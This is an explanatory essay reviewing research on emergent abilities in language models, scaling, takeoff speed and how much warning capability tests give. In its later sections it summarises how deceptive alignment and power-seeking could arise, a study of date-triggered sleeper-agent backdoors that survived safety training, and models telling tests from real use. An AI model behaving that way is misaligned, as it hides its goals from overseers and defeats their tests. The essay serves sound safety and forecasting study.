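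$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

Defining emergence by pre-training loss explains why the model size at which an ability appears keeps changing. Du and colleagues note that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA can beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because it was trained on more tokens and better data. This result fits poorly with the 2022 definition, which is based on model size, but under the loss-based definition it only means that the smaller model reached a lower loss.

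The new definition is less helpful for prediction. The formula gives a model size only if someone already knows $\eta$, and Du and colleagues found the threshold by looking at models that had crossed it. They also can't apply the 2.2 threshold to another company's models, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text. Like the 2022 definition, the verbal version doesn't require a sudden change, and only the equation includes the flat stretch before the threshold.

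### Identical models that end up in different places

Most scaling studies train one model of each size. But training is partly random, since the starting weights and the order of the data depend on a number called the random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their seeds, to see how much the seed matters.

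One experiment trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each network size. At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one for networks that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one for networks that had not. As the networks got bigger, the share that succeeded and the average score rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high.

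Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 0, and the share of runs that succeed rises from 5% to 20%, 50% and 80% across four model sizes. The average score rises from 4.5% to 18%, 45% and 72%, which looks gradual. But someone who trains one model of each size will see only zeros and 90s, probably with a jump near the middle. When Zhao and colleagues looked at individual seeds on a similar counting task, they could easily find one whose scores rose in a nearly straight line and another whose scores jumped suddenly, as in a typical example of emergence.

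Exact-match scoring might have created the two clusters, so they also used a continuous measure of error:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \max_{i}\, \ell_i(x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of test problems and $\ell_i(x)$ is the loss on the $i$th token of the correct answer to problem $x$. The measure takes the highest token loss in each answer and averages these losses over the problems. It is strict, but a small change in the token losses can't change it by much. The two clusters still appeared, so the networks really did differ, at least on their highest-loss tokens.

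No successful cluster appeared when the networks had fewer than three layers or only one attention head per layer. Single-layer networks perfectly added numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but never managed longer ones, however wide the networks were. So there was still a real, abrupt minimum size, but it was smaller than the size at which the most common score jumped. A researcher with one run per size would usually notice only the later jump and overestimate how big a network needs to be.

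Zhao and colleagues couldn't afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. With 10%, the copies split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring 25% or above. With more than 20%, all scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had no failures at 10%. The smaller model's split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the correct answers, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the losses formed a single cluster ($p < 0.001$).

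The ability that appeared in this experiment was modest. Guessing gets 25% on MMLU, so a model scoring near zero is failing to give valid answers, and much of the jump is the model learning to reply with one of the four letters. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the multiple-choice format also causes the jumps on MMLU in ordinary models. But the format can't fully explain Du and colleagues' results, because scores on RACE, a reading test they presented in a similar format, improved smoothly from the start.

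The two studies are in tension. Du and colleagues conclude that a model's training loss largely determines its scores, whatever its size. In the Qwen experiment, the training losses of the 80 copies formed a single smooth hump while their MMLU results formed clusters, so the training loss didn't show that some runs had failed. Both could be right if seeds matter mainly near the threshold, where a skill is only just within reach. Du and colleagues didn't repeat runs with different seeds, so their data can't settle this. However, randomising two layers of a finished model is quite different from training one from scratch, so the clusters might be less common in normal training.

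Random variation may also explain some cases in which performance falls as models grow. Wei pointed to tasks on which performance worsens over several model sizes and then suddenly improves, and doubted that any change of metric would make this look smooth. On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found ranges where the average fell as networks grew. The average among successful runs kept rising, so the overall average fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded.

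### Phase changes during training

The other evidence comes from watching a single network learn. The best-known case in language models is induction heads, the components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 models of up to 13 billion parameters. It measured how much a model was learning from context by subtracting the model's loss on the 500th token of a passage from its loss on the 50th. Early in training the difference was below 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it rose to roughly 0.4, where it stayed. A difference of 0.4 means that the extra context typically multiplies the probability the model gives the correct token by about 1.5.

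Since this measure is a difference between two losses, all-or-nothing scoring can't have caused the rise. The overall loss shows only the small bump that Christiano and Gwern discussed, but the changes on particular tokens are much bigger. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models suddenly got much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had appeared earlier in the text. They also got worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

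In small models, there is good evidence that induction heads cause the improvement. They normally need two layers of attention, and models with one layer never went through the change. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models went through it too. Removing the heads from small models made only of attention layers eliminated almost all of their learning from context. For the largest models the evidence is only correlational, and with about 15 snapshots per run it's hard to say how abrupt the change was. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a cleaner case, in which small transformers had to work out from examples which of two labels to apply. They first learned to pick between the two at random, then their loss dropped suddenly to almost zero as the induction circuits formed.

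In other networks, even the loss does not predict the jump. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on strings of random bits, for example 50 bits long. The right answer depended on whether the number of 1s in three particular positions was odd or even, and the networks had to discover which positions mattered. There are 19,600 ways to choose three positions from 50, and a network that uses only two of the right ones is still correct just half the time. For most of training, the networks usually did no better than guessing, and then they solved the problem quickly.

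Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that training steadily strengthens the network's connections to the relevant positions long before this affects its answers. The sudden improvement looks like a random search getting lucky, but a random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and they saw no early successes in a million runs. For one idealised type of network, they proved that the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all of the time before the network solves the problem. Two of their 15 main network designs had no plateau and improved steadily, so the jump depends on the network as well as the task.

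Barak and colleagues call a quantity that improves during such a plateau a hidden progress measure. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found two such measures for grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around after 112, so 100 + 20 is 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but took around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to do well on the rest.

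By studying the finished network, they worked out that it adds numbers by rotating around a circle, rather like the hand of a clock. To decide whether $c$ is the answer to $a + b$, it adds up terms of the form

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a + b - c)\right)$$

for five values of $k$. Every term is at its maximum when $c$ is correct, and for other values of $c$ the terms tend to cancel out. Knowing this, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier checkpoints and ask how well the network did using only those five frequencies (the "restricted loss"), and how well it did on its training examples without them (the "excluded loss").

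They found that training had three stages. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorised. From then until about epoch 9,400, the restricted loss fell and the excluded loss rose, so the network was increasingly using the circular method, but its ordinary loss on both old and new examples hardly moved. Finally, weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, removed the memorised answers, and the loss on new examples suddenly dropped. Most of the change that mattered had already happened by then. Loss on new examples is a continuous metric, so using it instead of accuracy would not have revealed that earlier change.

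These measures explain a jump better than they predict one. To calculate them, Nanda and colleagues needed the five frequencies, which they found in the finished network. They say they have no general way to predict when the change will happen. Gwern similarly objected that the smooth log-likelihood curves came without a critical value. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of neural networks, notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

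The same review does mention a theory of grokking that made successful predictions. Vikrant Varma and colleagues described grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one that weight decay favours. They predicted and then observed that a network that had learned the general rule could lose it, and that some networks would learn it only partially. These results are encouraging, but the tasks were very simple, and researchers don't have a comparable theory of how a language model learns to hack.

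A more recent study of training is less convincing. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write like Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds. Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of the correct words it wrote rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of its misspelled words peaked and then collapsed, and the spacing of correct words became more regular than chance would produce. The loss curves showed nothing unusual at that point.

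Hong and Hong present this as an answer to the mirage paper, because they used several continuous statistics and all of them changed at once. But each statistic depends on deciding whether a string of letters is a real word, and that decision is all-or-nothing. The model has to get all three letters of "you" right for the word to count. The mirage paper would predict a smooth loss alongside a sudden change in the number of perfect words. Hong and Hong acknowledge that they didn't look inside the network, so they can't show that anything there reorganised.

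### How gradual parts can make an abrupt whole

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who co-wrote the study of bit strings, suggested in a December 2023 post on Windows on Theory that emergence could be both real and a mirage. He compared it to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases gradually with training, while her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Measuring the height would make her progress predictable. But many real tasks, particularly those involving reasoning, require several things to go right, and Barak pointed out that we may not know how to break them into simpler, predictable parts until a model has solved them.

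The skills a task requires also need not improve together. Suppose a task needs five independent skills, and a model has a 90% success rate on four of them and 10% on the fifth. It will complete the task 6.6% of the time. If the fifth skill then improves to 90%, the success rate rises to 59%, while the average across the five skills rises only from 74% to 90%. To predict the jump, a forecaster would have to know in advance that the fifth skill was the bottleneck and track it instead of the average.

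This helps reconcile the mirage paper with the other findings. When GPT-3 adds two numbers, the parts of the task are visible in its output, so researchers can give it credit for each correct digit. When a model answers an exam question with a single letter, it may need to understand the question, remember a fact and connect that fact to an option before it outputs anything. If it can't do one of these, the probability of the correct letter can stay at 25% even while it gets better at the others. The bit-string problem works the same way, because the network has to combine three positions to produce one answer. In these cases, no metric applied to the answers can give partial credit, so researchers have to test the parts separately or look inside the model.

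Barak's post makes an argument but presents no new data, and nobody has shown that what he describes happened on MMLU. His explanation still fits the evidence better than the claim that all jumps are artefacts or the claim that every jump reflects a sudden change inside the model.

### Jumps over training and jumps over model size

The studies differ in what they varied:

| Study | What varied | What changed abruptly |
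|---|---|---|
| Wei | Model size | Loss on phonetic transcription |
| Du and colleagues | Training time and model size, both expressed as loss | Exam scores began to rise from chance |
| Zhao and colleagues | Random seed, model size and training data | The most common score, and results in individual runs |
| Olsson and colleagues | Training time | Ability to learn from context |
| Barak and colleagues | Mainly training time | Accuracy and loss on bit strings |
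| Nanda and colleagues | Training time | Accuracy and loss on unseen sums |
| Hong and Hong | Training time | Statistics of the words produced |

A phase change during training doesn't have to produce a jump between small and large models. Every model with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues studied went through the change early in training, with the large ones 1 or 2% of the way through. The finished models gained about the same amount from context whether they had 13 million or 13 billion parameters, so comparing only those models would not reveal the sudden change.

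A jump between sizes does appear if small models finish training before the change and large ones finish after it. This happened with the threshold that Du and colleagues found, because their 28 smaller models finished training before passing it. A large model will cross the threshold partway through training, and a developer who tests checkpoints can see it happen. Testing one every 43 billion tokens gives about 70 tests in a run of 3 trillion. The developer can then stop training early, but the tests don't show beforehand that the run will produce the ability. Checkpoints can also be misleading, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which improves the model. Du and colleagues trained the 28 smaller models separately partly for this reason, and their intermediate checkpoints followed the same trend with more scatter.

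Testing checkpoints of a small model won't help predict an ability that the model is too small to learn. Zhao's results suggest repeating the small runs instead. If 10% of models at some size acquire an ability, a developer has a 10% chance of seeing it after training one model and an 88% chance of seeing it at least once after training 20. In the addition experiment, these rare successes appeared at smaller sizes than the jump in the typical run, so they would have given some warning. At the largest scale, where a company may train only one model, even a forecaster who knew the exact success rate could give only the probability that the model would acquire the ability.

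## How arguments about discontinuity were restated

*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) appeared in early April 2023, a few weeks before the mirage paper. In it, Bowman set out views he thought were fairly common among the people building the models, including that important behaviours emerge unpredictably as companies spend more on training. He compared investing in a larger model to "buying a mystery box", because a company can be confident of getting valuable new abilities without knowing which ones.

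The mirage paper affects only part of his evidence. He cited the sudden improvements in Wei and colleagues' survey, which might look gradual under a different metric. But he also pointed out that people apparently discovered GPT-3's few-shot learning only after OpenAI had trained it, and its chain-of-thought reasoning several months after its public release. A better metric would not have revealed these abilities sooner if nobody was testing for them.

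His other example was a forecasting competition held in summer 2021. It offered experienced forecasters cash, evidence and access to experts, and asked them to predict the best scores on two tasks for each of the next four years. A year later, the actual results were already well above the consensus forecast for 2024. Forecasters can underestimate the pace of progress even if scores rise smoothly.

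### What changed in the texts

The clearest revision is in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), which argues that AIs trained like today's could learn to pursue goals that conflict with people's interests. A later version defends reasoning informally about risks that nobody has observed yet, partly because emergent behaviours might surface "with little lead time". An endnote to that sentence cites the mirage paper, so it must date from after April 2023. The endnote acknowledges that new abilities might be predictable, because researchers can choose a metric on which progress is gradual, but adds that, as far as the authors know, researchers "have not yet successfully predicted emerging capabilities, except posthoc".

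Ngo and colleagues therefore kept the claim about lead time and added a defence of it. The defence is a fair reply to the mirage paper, which did not forecast any new model's performance, and it closely resembles Gwern's complaint about retrodiction. It is less clear how far the defence applies to other work, because OpenAI had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with far less compute. But extending the trend of a score that is already improving is easier than predicting an ability that small models don't visibly have.

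Wei also gave some ground, by accepting that softer metrics can make improvement look smooth.

Other arguments changed without reference to the mirage paper. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2021 that evolution is a poor analogy for how people will create AGI. He still holds that view in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a long review of the sharp left turn debate, but he defends the idea of such a turn on other grounds.

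| Argument | Before April 2023 | Later version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo and colleagues on lead time | Paper first posted in 2022 | New behaviours may appear with little lead time, and nobody has predicted them beforehand | Revised, citing the mirage paper |
| Wei on emergent abilities | Sudden and unpredictable | Sometimes smooth under softer metrics, but the usual score is still unpredictable | Revised in reply to the argument about metrics |
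| Byrnes on evolution | A poor analogy for building AGI | Still a poor analogy | Unchanged |
| The sharp left turn | Soares: one AI's abilities generalise far beyond its training | Byrnes: AIs begin to learn autonomously without limit | Reworded by another author, without citing the mirage paper |

This sample is too small to show how safety researchers as a whole responded. The dates also don't show that the mirage paper influenced Byrnes. He discusses several developments that came after the paper, including OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason at length by practising on problems with known answers. He is also mostly replying to people who disputed the evolution analogy.

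### Pope's numbers for the human case

Pope had published the best-known of those objections on 11 April 2023, also before the mirage paper. He argued that AI training lacks the bottleneck that humans escaped by passing on what they learned. To estimate the size of that bottleneck, he assumed that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. That gives about 1.2 billion updates per generation, compared with one round of natural selection. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in their culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

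These figures are only illustrative, since a brain's update and a round of natural selection are different kinds of thing. But a gap this large doesn't depend much on the exact assumptions.

AI developers do throw some learning away, because they usually train each new model from scratch. Pope replied that this wastes comparatively little, since each leading model uses far more compute than the one before. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used

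$$\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{1000} + \dots = \frac{1}{9}$$

of the compute of the newest one. Reusing all of it perfectly would be like training the newest model with 11% more compute, which is nowhere near a billionfold gain.

Pope compared drawing lessons from evolution to taking car safety advice from a company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. He argued that developers could repeat evolution's sharp left turn only by building a learning process inside their training process, giving the inner one about a billion times more optimisation power, and letting it run without supervision. Researchers have tried nested learning on a small scale. One method used 10 to 40 times more compute on the inner process than on the outer one, and later work got about the same performance with almost all of the inner process removed.

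Pope also claimed that the abilities of individual human ancestors had grown smoothly with brain size. If he is right, this weakens a comparison that Ngo and colleagues make in another endnote. They observe that human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzees', while developers regularly make neural networks three times larger. But if most of the difference in ability between humans and chimpanzees comes from accumulated culture, it is weak evidence of what tripling a network would do. Pope gave no measurements of ancestral abilities, though, so he was assuming that they grew smoothly.

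### A step from learning autonomously

Zvi Mowshowitz and Jan Kulveit replied to the post in 2023. Byrnes thought Mowshowitz mostly answered specific points without adding new arguments. Kulveit's reply was about how little anyone understands what happened with human culture, and Byrnes said it only confused him.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection differs too much from AI training for us to learn much from the comparison. But he argues that a civilisation has to select good ideas and keep building on them, not just pass them on quickly. Language models take in human knowledge very quickly, and Pope took this to mean that they had already gained most of what culture gave humans. Byrnes thinks they still depended on people to judge new ideas and decide which to keep.

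His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, without having received any new data. DeepMind's AlphaZero could similarly improve at chess by playing against itself, but it had a simulator that determined with certainty who had won. AI systems that search for mathematical proofs can use a program to check each one. Human mathematicians developed their subject without such a checker because they have a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with what they already know. This sense, which he calls discernment, improves with practice. People also use it in fields like law, business and military strategy, where nothing can instantly confirm that an answer is right.

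The disagreement extends to how much an AI could learn without new experiments. Pope expected AIs to struggle to extend their competence to a new field without gathering data from it. Byrnes replied that good judgement determines which experiments are worth running, and that some scientists make far more lasting progress per measurement than others. In his own field, neuroscience, the data often already exist in papers that nobody has analysed well. This is a good reason not to estimate an AI's progress by counting its experiments. However, better judgement can't remove every delay, since even a well-chosen trial can take a year.

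In its written reasoning, o1 often noticed that something didn't fit and changed course, and Byrnes did not deny that language models had judgement. But he thought the models available in early 2025 could not build on such corrections permanently. A model's correction lasted only as long as the text it was working on, unless developers later trained on it, whereas a person who finds a mistake can drop the belief for good.

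That limitation looks much like the bottleneck Pope described in animals, whose learning is lost when they die. His calculation covers training compute but leaves out what models work out during use. If developers found a reliable way for models to keep and share that knowledge, something like the human transition might still be possible, though nobody has shown that the gain would be nearly as large as it was for humans.

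Byrnes replaces the evolution analogy with a story in which a designer called Ev stands for an AI's programmers and a human lifetime of learning stands for the AI's training. Ev builds the human brain 100,000 years ago, tests it in Africa, and leaves. When she returns today, people have much the same brains but have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons without outside help. Language models, by contrast, improved because people gave them more layers, better data and new training methods.

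Byrnes expects a single system to become more capable the longer it runs. Scaling curves don't measure this, because they compare finished models of different sizes or amounts of training. In the comments on his review, a reader argued that progress would be gradual, citing an estimate by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, that the compute needed for pre-training rises as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. If that means halving the error takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much compute, then spending more on the same methods will produce only slow gains. Byrnes answered that autonomous learning is a way to improve that is unrelated to scaling.

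His version of the sharp left turn is also less sudden than the name suggests. He thinks a single training run with a better method might produce the change, but he would bet on a more gradual transition of perhaps a couple of years. He expects people to waste that time. The reader found this fairly close to his own view, but would still be surprised if a sharp left turn came without warning in a world of continuous progress.

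Byrnes's prediction is hard to test, as Soares's was, because he holds that observing models from before the transition can't settle the question. But he says what those models lack, so researchers can look for it. Some of his evidence is out of date. He wrote that AI had not autonomously proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture, and AI systems have since proved several. These proofs are major advances in finding and judging ideas, but mathematics is the field where a program can check the answers. They don't show whether an AI can keep building on its own discoveries in business or military strategy.

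### A step from AI doing AI research

AI systems could also speed up progress by doing the work of AI researchers. Byrnes distinguishes this from autonomous learning. He says it would be as if early humans had used biotechnology or selective breeding to create more intelligent descendants.

Ngo and colleagues think that AI progress will probably accelerate a lot once AGIs can automate building better AGIs. They note that AI was already contributing on a smaller scale, for example by writing code, generating training data and designing chips. Pope rejects the evolution analogy but also accepts that this automation could cause a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid rise to far greater abilities. He expects progress to speed up sharply around when AIs contribute more to the research than humans do.

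A bend of this kind is a change in the rate of progress, so capabilities need not jump at all. A simple model shows how extreme the result can be while remaining smooth. Let $A$ be the ability of the AIs doing the research, and suppose that it grows at a rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{1+\beta}$$

where $k$ is a positive constant and $\beta$ describes how strongly better AIs speed up further progress. If $\beta = 0$, ability doubles at regular intervals. If $\beta = 1$, each doubling takes half as long as the previous one, so a first doubling that takes 12 months will be followed by doublings that take 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The model then predicts unlimited ability after 24 months, which obviously can't happen, but it has no discontinuity before that point. If $\beta$ is negative because good ideas get harder to find, the doublings become slower instead.

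Scaling laws estimate how much a given amount of compute will improve a model. They don't estimate how quickly AI researchers will find better algorithms or how much computing hardware they will have, so they don't give the value of $\beta$. The mirage paper therefore has little bearing on this mechanism.

Pope gave reasons to think that such a takeoff would be safer than the human one. He expected it to be less abrupt, because neither AI-driven research nor AIs gathering their own training data would suddenly introduce a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than the previous one. Developers could also study both processes in current systems. He also expected abilities to spread across fields less suddenly, since humans became so general by expanding what they learned from, which took time.

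He also predicted that alignment methods would mostly keep working as capabilities improved. He listed eight alignment methods and eleven recent technical advances, such as more efficient training, and expected no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 combinations. He suggested testing randomly chosen pairs, which is a useful proposal, but he reported no such tests in the post, and the advances he listed came from human researchers making fairly modest changes. He was more worried about AIs repeatedly refining their own training data, because models get their values and goals largely from data, and the longer-term effects of such a loop are hard to predict.

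### Continuous but fast

The older dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky was about takeoff speed and did not rest on benchmark jumps either. They argued about GPT-3 in 2021, but by then they had disagreed for several years. Christiano defined a slow takeoff in economic terms in 2018, two years before GPT-3's addition results. Under his definition, world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Yudkowsky expected AI to become overwhelmingly powerful before it had transformed the economy in this way.

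Christiano's slow takeoff is extremely fast by ordinary standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, whereas one growing at 3% a year takes 23 years to double. Someone can therefore agree with him that progress will be continuous and still think governments won't keep up. Steinhardt made a similar point in 2021 when he compared how quickly new AI capabilities spread with how slowly institutions respond.

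This restatement is logically sound, and the mirage paper gives no reason to reject it. The forecasting competition that Bowman described is modest evidence for it, because it shows that well-informed people can badly underestimate the pace of progress. But smooth progress could also be slow enough to handle. Showing that it will be too fast requires estimating how quickly a particular capability is growing, which a smooth curve may provide, and how long people would need to respond, which it cannot.

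### Whether the danger ever depended on a jump

Some arguments that AI could be dangerous don't depend on a jump in capability. Ngo and colleagues describe how an AI that wants something other than what its developers intend might learn to behave well during training, because good behaviour makes people more likely to trust and deploy it and makes training less likely to change its goals. The AI may then start seeking power if it can tell that training is over and expects to get away with it. Its behaviour would change abruptly even though its abilities had stayed the same.

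The necessary abilities could develop gradually. Ngo and colleagues describe situational awareness, an AI's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, as a spectrum from basic to advanced. They found that a March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of hard questions about matters such as its own architecture and training. In another test, it perfectly distinguished news articles that could have been in its training data from ones that could not. They acknowledge that this second test covers only one kind of difference. An AI that can spot a recent news article may still be unable to tell whether it is in a safety test.

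Safety researchers also cite a 2024 study in which Evan Hubinger's team trained language models to behave well when the date suggested training and badly when it suggested deployment. A change of date could therefore suddenly change the models' behaviour. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived safety training. Because the team had planted the behaviour deliberately, the study shows that it can persist, but not that ordinary training would create it.

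The claim about emergent behaviours plays a smaller part in their argument. It is one of three reasons they give for studying severe risks before anyone has seen them, along with the difficulty of verifying neural networks and the rapid pace of AI progress. If every new ability turned out to be predictable, that reason would no longer hold, but the rest of their argument would.

Gradual progress could still make the danger easier to manage, because developers might see clumsy attempts at deception before competent ones. But Ngo and colleagues warn that punishing the misbehaviour people notice may teach an AI which kinds go unnoticed. Seeing early failures therefore helps only if developers can tell whether they have removed the problem or hidden it.

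The sharp left turn likewise requires capabilities to outrun alignment, but not overnight. Yudkowsky argues that mistaken beliefs lead to wrong predictions, which allow them to be corrected, while nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the training examples but goes wrong elsewhere. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, and Pope argue instead that alignment will probably generalise further than capabilities. Byrnes summarises their case as saying that knowing what you want is usually easier than knowing how to achieve it. For example, he knows he is against making a super-plague even though he has no idea how to make one.

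Byrnes thinks that much depends on supervision. If people check each discovery as an AI makes it, they can say what they want in each new situation. If AIs keep inventing technologies and ways of thinking without people keeping track, the AIs' original goals may lead to outcomes nobody anticipated. For instance, if evolution were a designer who gave humans drives that led them to have many descendants, she would be surprised to find them using birth control. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace reply that humans have not gone extinct and mostly still want children, so she should be fairly pleased.

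Byrnes is more pessimistic because he doubts that people will stay involved in every step once AIs can work without them. On this view, it matters a great deal how gradual the transition is, because people can check discoveries only if they have time to understand them.

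## How arguments about warning time were restated

Warning time is the interval between the first measurable sign of a dangerous capability and a model having it in usable form. Before the mirage paper, safety researchers often argued that it might be zero because benchmark scores had jumped without notice. In the later version of the argument, even an ability that grows smoothly can surprise people if they measure the wrong thing, test too rarely or fail to bring out what a model can do.

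The two versions of the argument overlapped for a while, and both appear in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 proposal by Markus Anderljung and colleagues for governing the most capable models. It describes an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which dangerous abilities arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, both during development and after release. It argues that abilities can improve suddenly with scale. It also points out that people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model through better prompts, extra tools and further training, which is true whether abilities improve smoothly or suddenly with scale.

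In its 2024 explainer, CSET relied much less on capability jumps. It accepted that smooth metrics have made forecasting easier and described the gaps that remain.

The first International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts wrote for governments in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma." If governments act early on weak evidence, they may impose measures that turn out to be unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared when the harm arrives. This dilemma arises only if progress is fast compared with the time it takes to gather evidence, but the progress doesn't have to be discontinuous.

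### Why there could be little warning without a jump

One reason is that there may be no smooth measure of the dangerous task. A plan for a biological attack, unlike an arithmetic problem, has no answer key that lets evaluators give partial credit. They could divide the work into stages and score each one, but they would have to know which stages are hard and how a gain in one affects the whole. Even a good measure might not be enough, since CSET, like Habryka, doubts that benchmark forecasts are much help in predicting real-world effects.

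Methods for eliciting a model's capabilities can also improve after evaluators have tested it, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting, so a test result is closer to a minimum than to a measurement of everything the model can do. Failed attacks are similarly inconclusive, because an automated search may find a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards even if a tester working by hand can't.

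The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, added that models had become more likely to tell tests apart from real use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more frequent testing won't necessarily give more warning.

The harm may also be all-or-nothing, as in the earlier example of a model that can design 90% of a pathogen. But how complete a plan must be to be dangerous depends on the user, since an expert may be able to fix flaws that a beginner could not. Evaluators therefore have to decide whose success they are measuring.

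Researchers can't forecast an ability they never thought to measure. Broader testing helps, but it is expensive and nobody can test for everything.

These arguments are better than the inference from GPT-3's addition scores, but they are hard to refute in their general form, because someone can always say that a reassuring result came from a bad test or poor elicitation. They become easier to assess when someone specifies the test, how often developers run it and what level of success would be dangerous.

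### How much warning a test can give

Suppose that a dangerous task requires 20 correct tokens in a row. The smallest model has a loss of 0.5 per token on the task, and the loss falls with training compute to the power of −0.3. If mistakes are independent, the $p^L$ formula for exact answers gives

$$\text{success rate} = e^{-20 \times 0.5 \times C^{-0.3}}$$

where $C$ is compute relative to the smallest model. Each fourfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss. The last column below gives the chance that a test of 100 such tasks would record at least one success.

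| Compute | Loss per token | Success rate | Chance that the test records a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.14% | 13% |
| 16 | 0.22 | 1.3% | 73% |
| 64 | 0.14 | 5.7% | 99.7% |
| 256 | 0.09 | 15% | Almost 100% |

The third model would probably be the first to succeed on the test, though it has a 27% chance of not succeeding at all. An evaluator who dismissed a single success as a fluke would wait for the fourth model, which would typically succeed five or six times.

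A forecaster who measured the loss could do much better. They could estimate the exponent from the first two models and predict a 15% success rate for the fifth, which uses 64 times as much compute as the second. The forecast would be useful even if the estimate were somewhat wrong, since an exponent of −0.25 would imply 8% and one of −0.35 would imply 24%. These forecasts assume that the trend continues and that the forecaster knows which 20 tokens count as success.

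How long the warning lasts depends on how quickly compute grows. If it grows tenfold a year, each fourfold step takes about seven months, so the gap between the third model and the fifth is about 14 months. If it grows a hundredfold a year, the gap is about seven months.

But 15% is too high a danger level if a user can easily try 100 times and recognise a correct answer. That user has a 73% chance of succeeding with the third model, the same as the test's chance of detecting the ability, so the test gives no warning. A skilled user who can find and fix one wrong token would also raise the second model's success rate from 0.14% to 1.2%, nearly as much as a fourfold increase in compute would.

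Better elicitation could have the same effect. The third model's success rate would rise immediately from 1.3% to 5.7% if a new prompting method cut its loss by a third, and there would be no new training run to trigger another test.

The example makes forecasting look easier than it is, because real tasks rarely come with a clean loss curve and their errors aren't independent. But its steep exponent of −0.3 also makes forecasting look harder. With an exponent of −0.05, which is closer to some scaling laws for general text, the first fourfold increase would raise the success rate only from 0.005% to 0.009%.

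### Testing intervals and safety buffers

AI companies began allowing for this in their policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels used in laboratories, and requires stronger safeguards at higher levels.

Anthropic pointed out that the comparison is imperfect because the highest biosafety levels cover particular existing pathogens, whereas the higher AI levels cover systems that nobody has built. The company would have to act on parts of the policy before it could specify the rest, which it described as "building the airplane while flying it". It therefore chose not to define every future level at the start. This is a sensible response to not knowing which abilities will matter, but the company has to recognise a new danger in time to write the test for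 it.

The first policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computation. It also required them every three months, to catch gains from further training and new tools. It set a safety buffer so that the tests would give warning while a model still needed at least six times more effective compute to reach the dangerous level.

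The buffer is larger than the interval to leave time to respond if a model passes the alarm point just after a test. The next test comes at four times as much compute, and the danger begins at six times, so compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 between the two. At tenfold growth a year, that leaves about two months to finish the tests and strengthen the safeguards. A company that had planned its safeguards in advance might manage that, but one that had not probably couldn't.

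Whether a test can provide such a buffer depends on the success rate at which the danger begins. In the worked example, if the danger begins at 15%, a model with a sixth of the compute needed to reach that rate would succeed 3.9% of the time, and a 100-task test would usually record about four successes. If the danger begins at 1.3%, a model with a sixth of the compute needed would succeed 0.06% of the time. The same test would have a 94% chance of recording no successes, and evaluators would need more than 5,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They would do better to measure the loss or use easier versions of the task.

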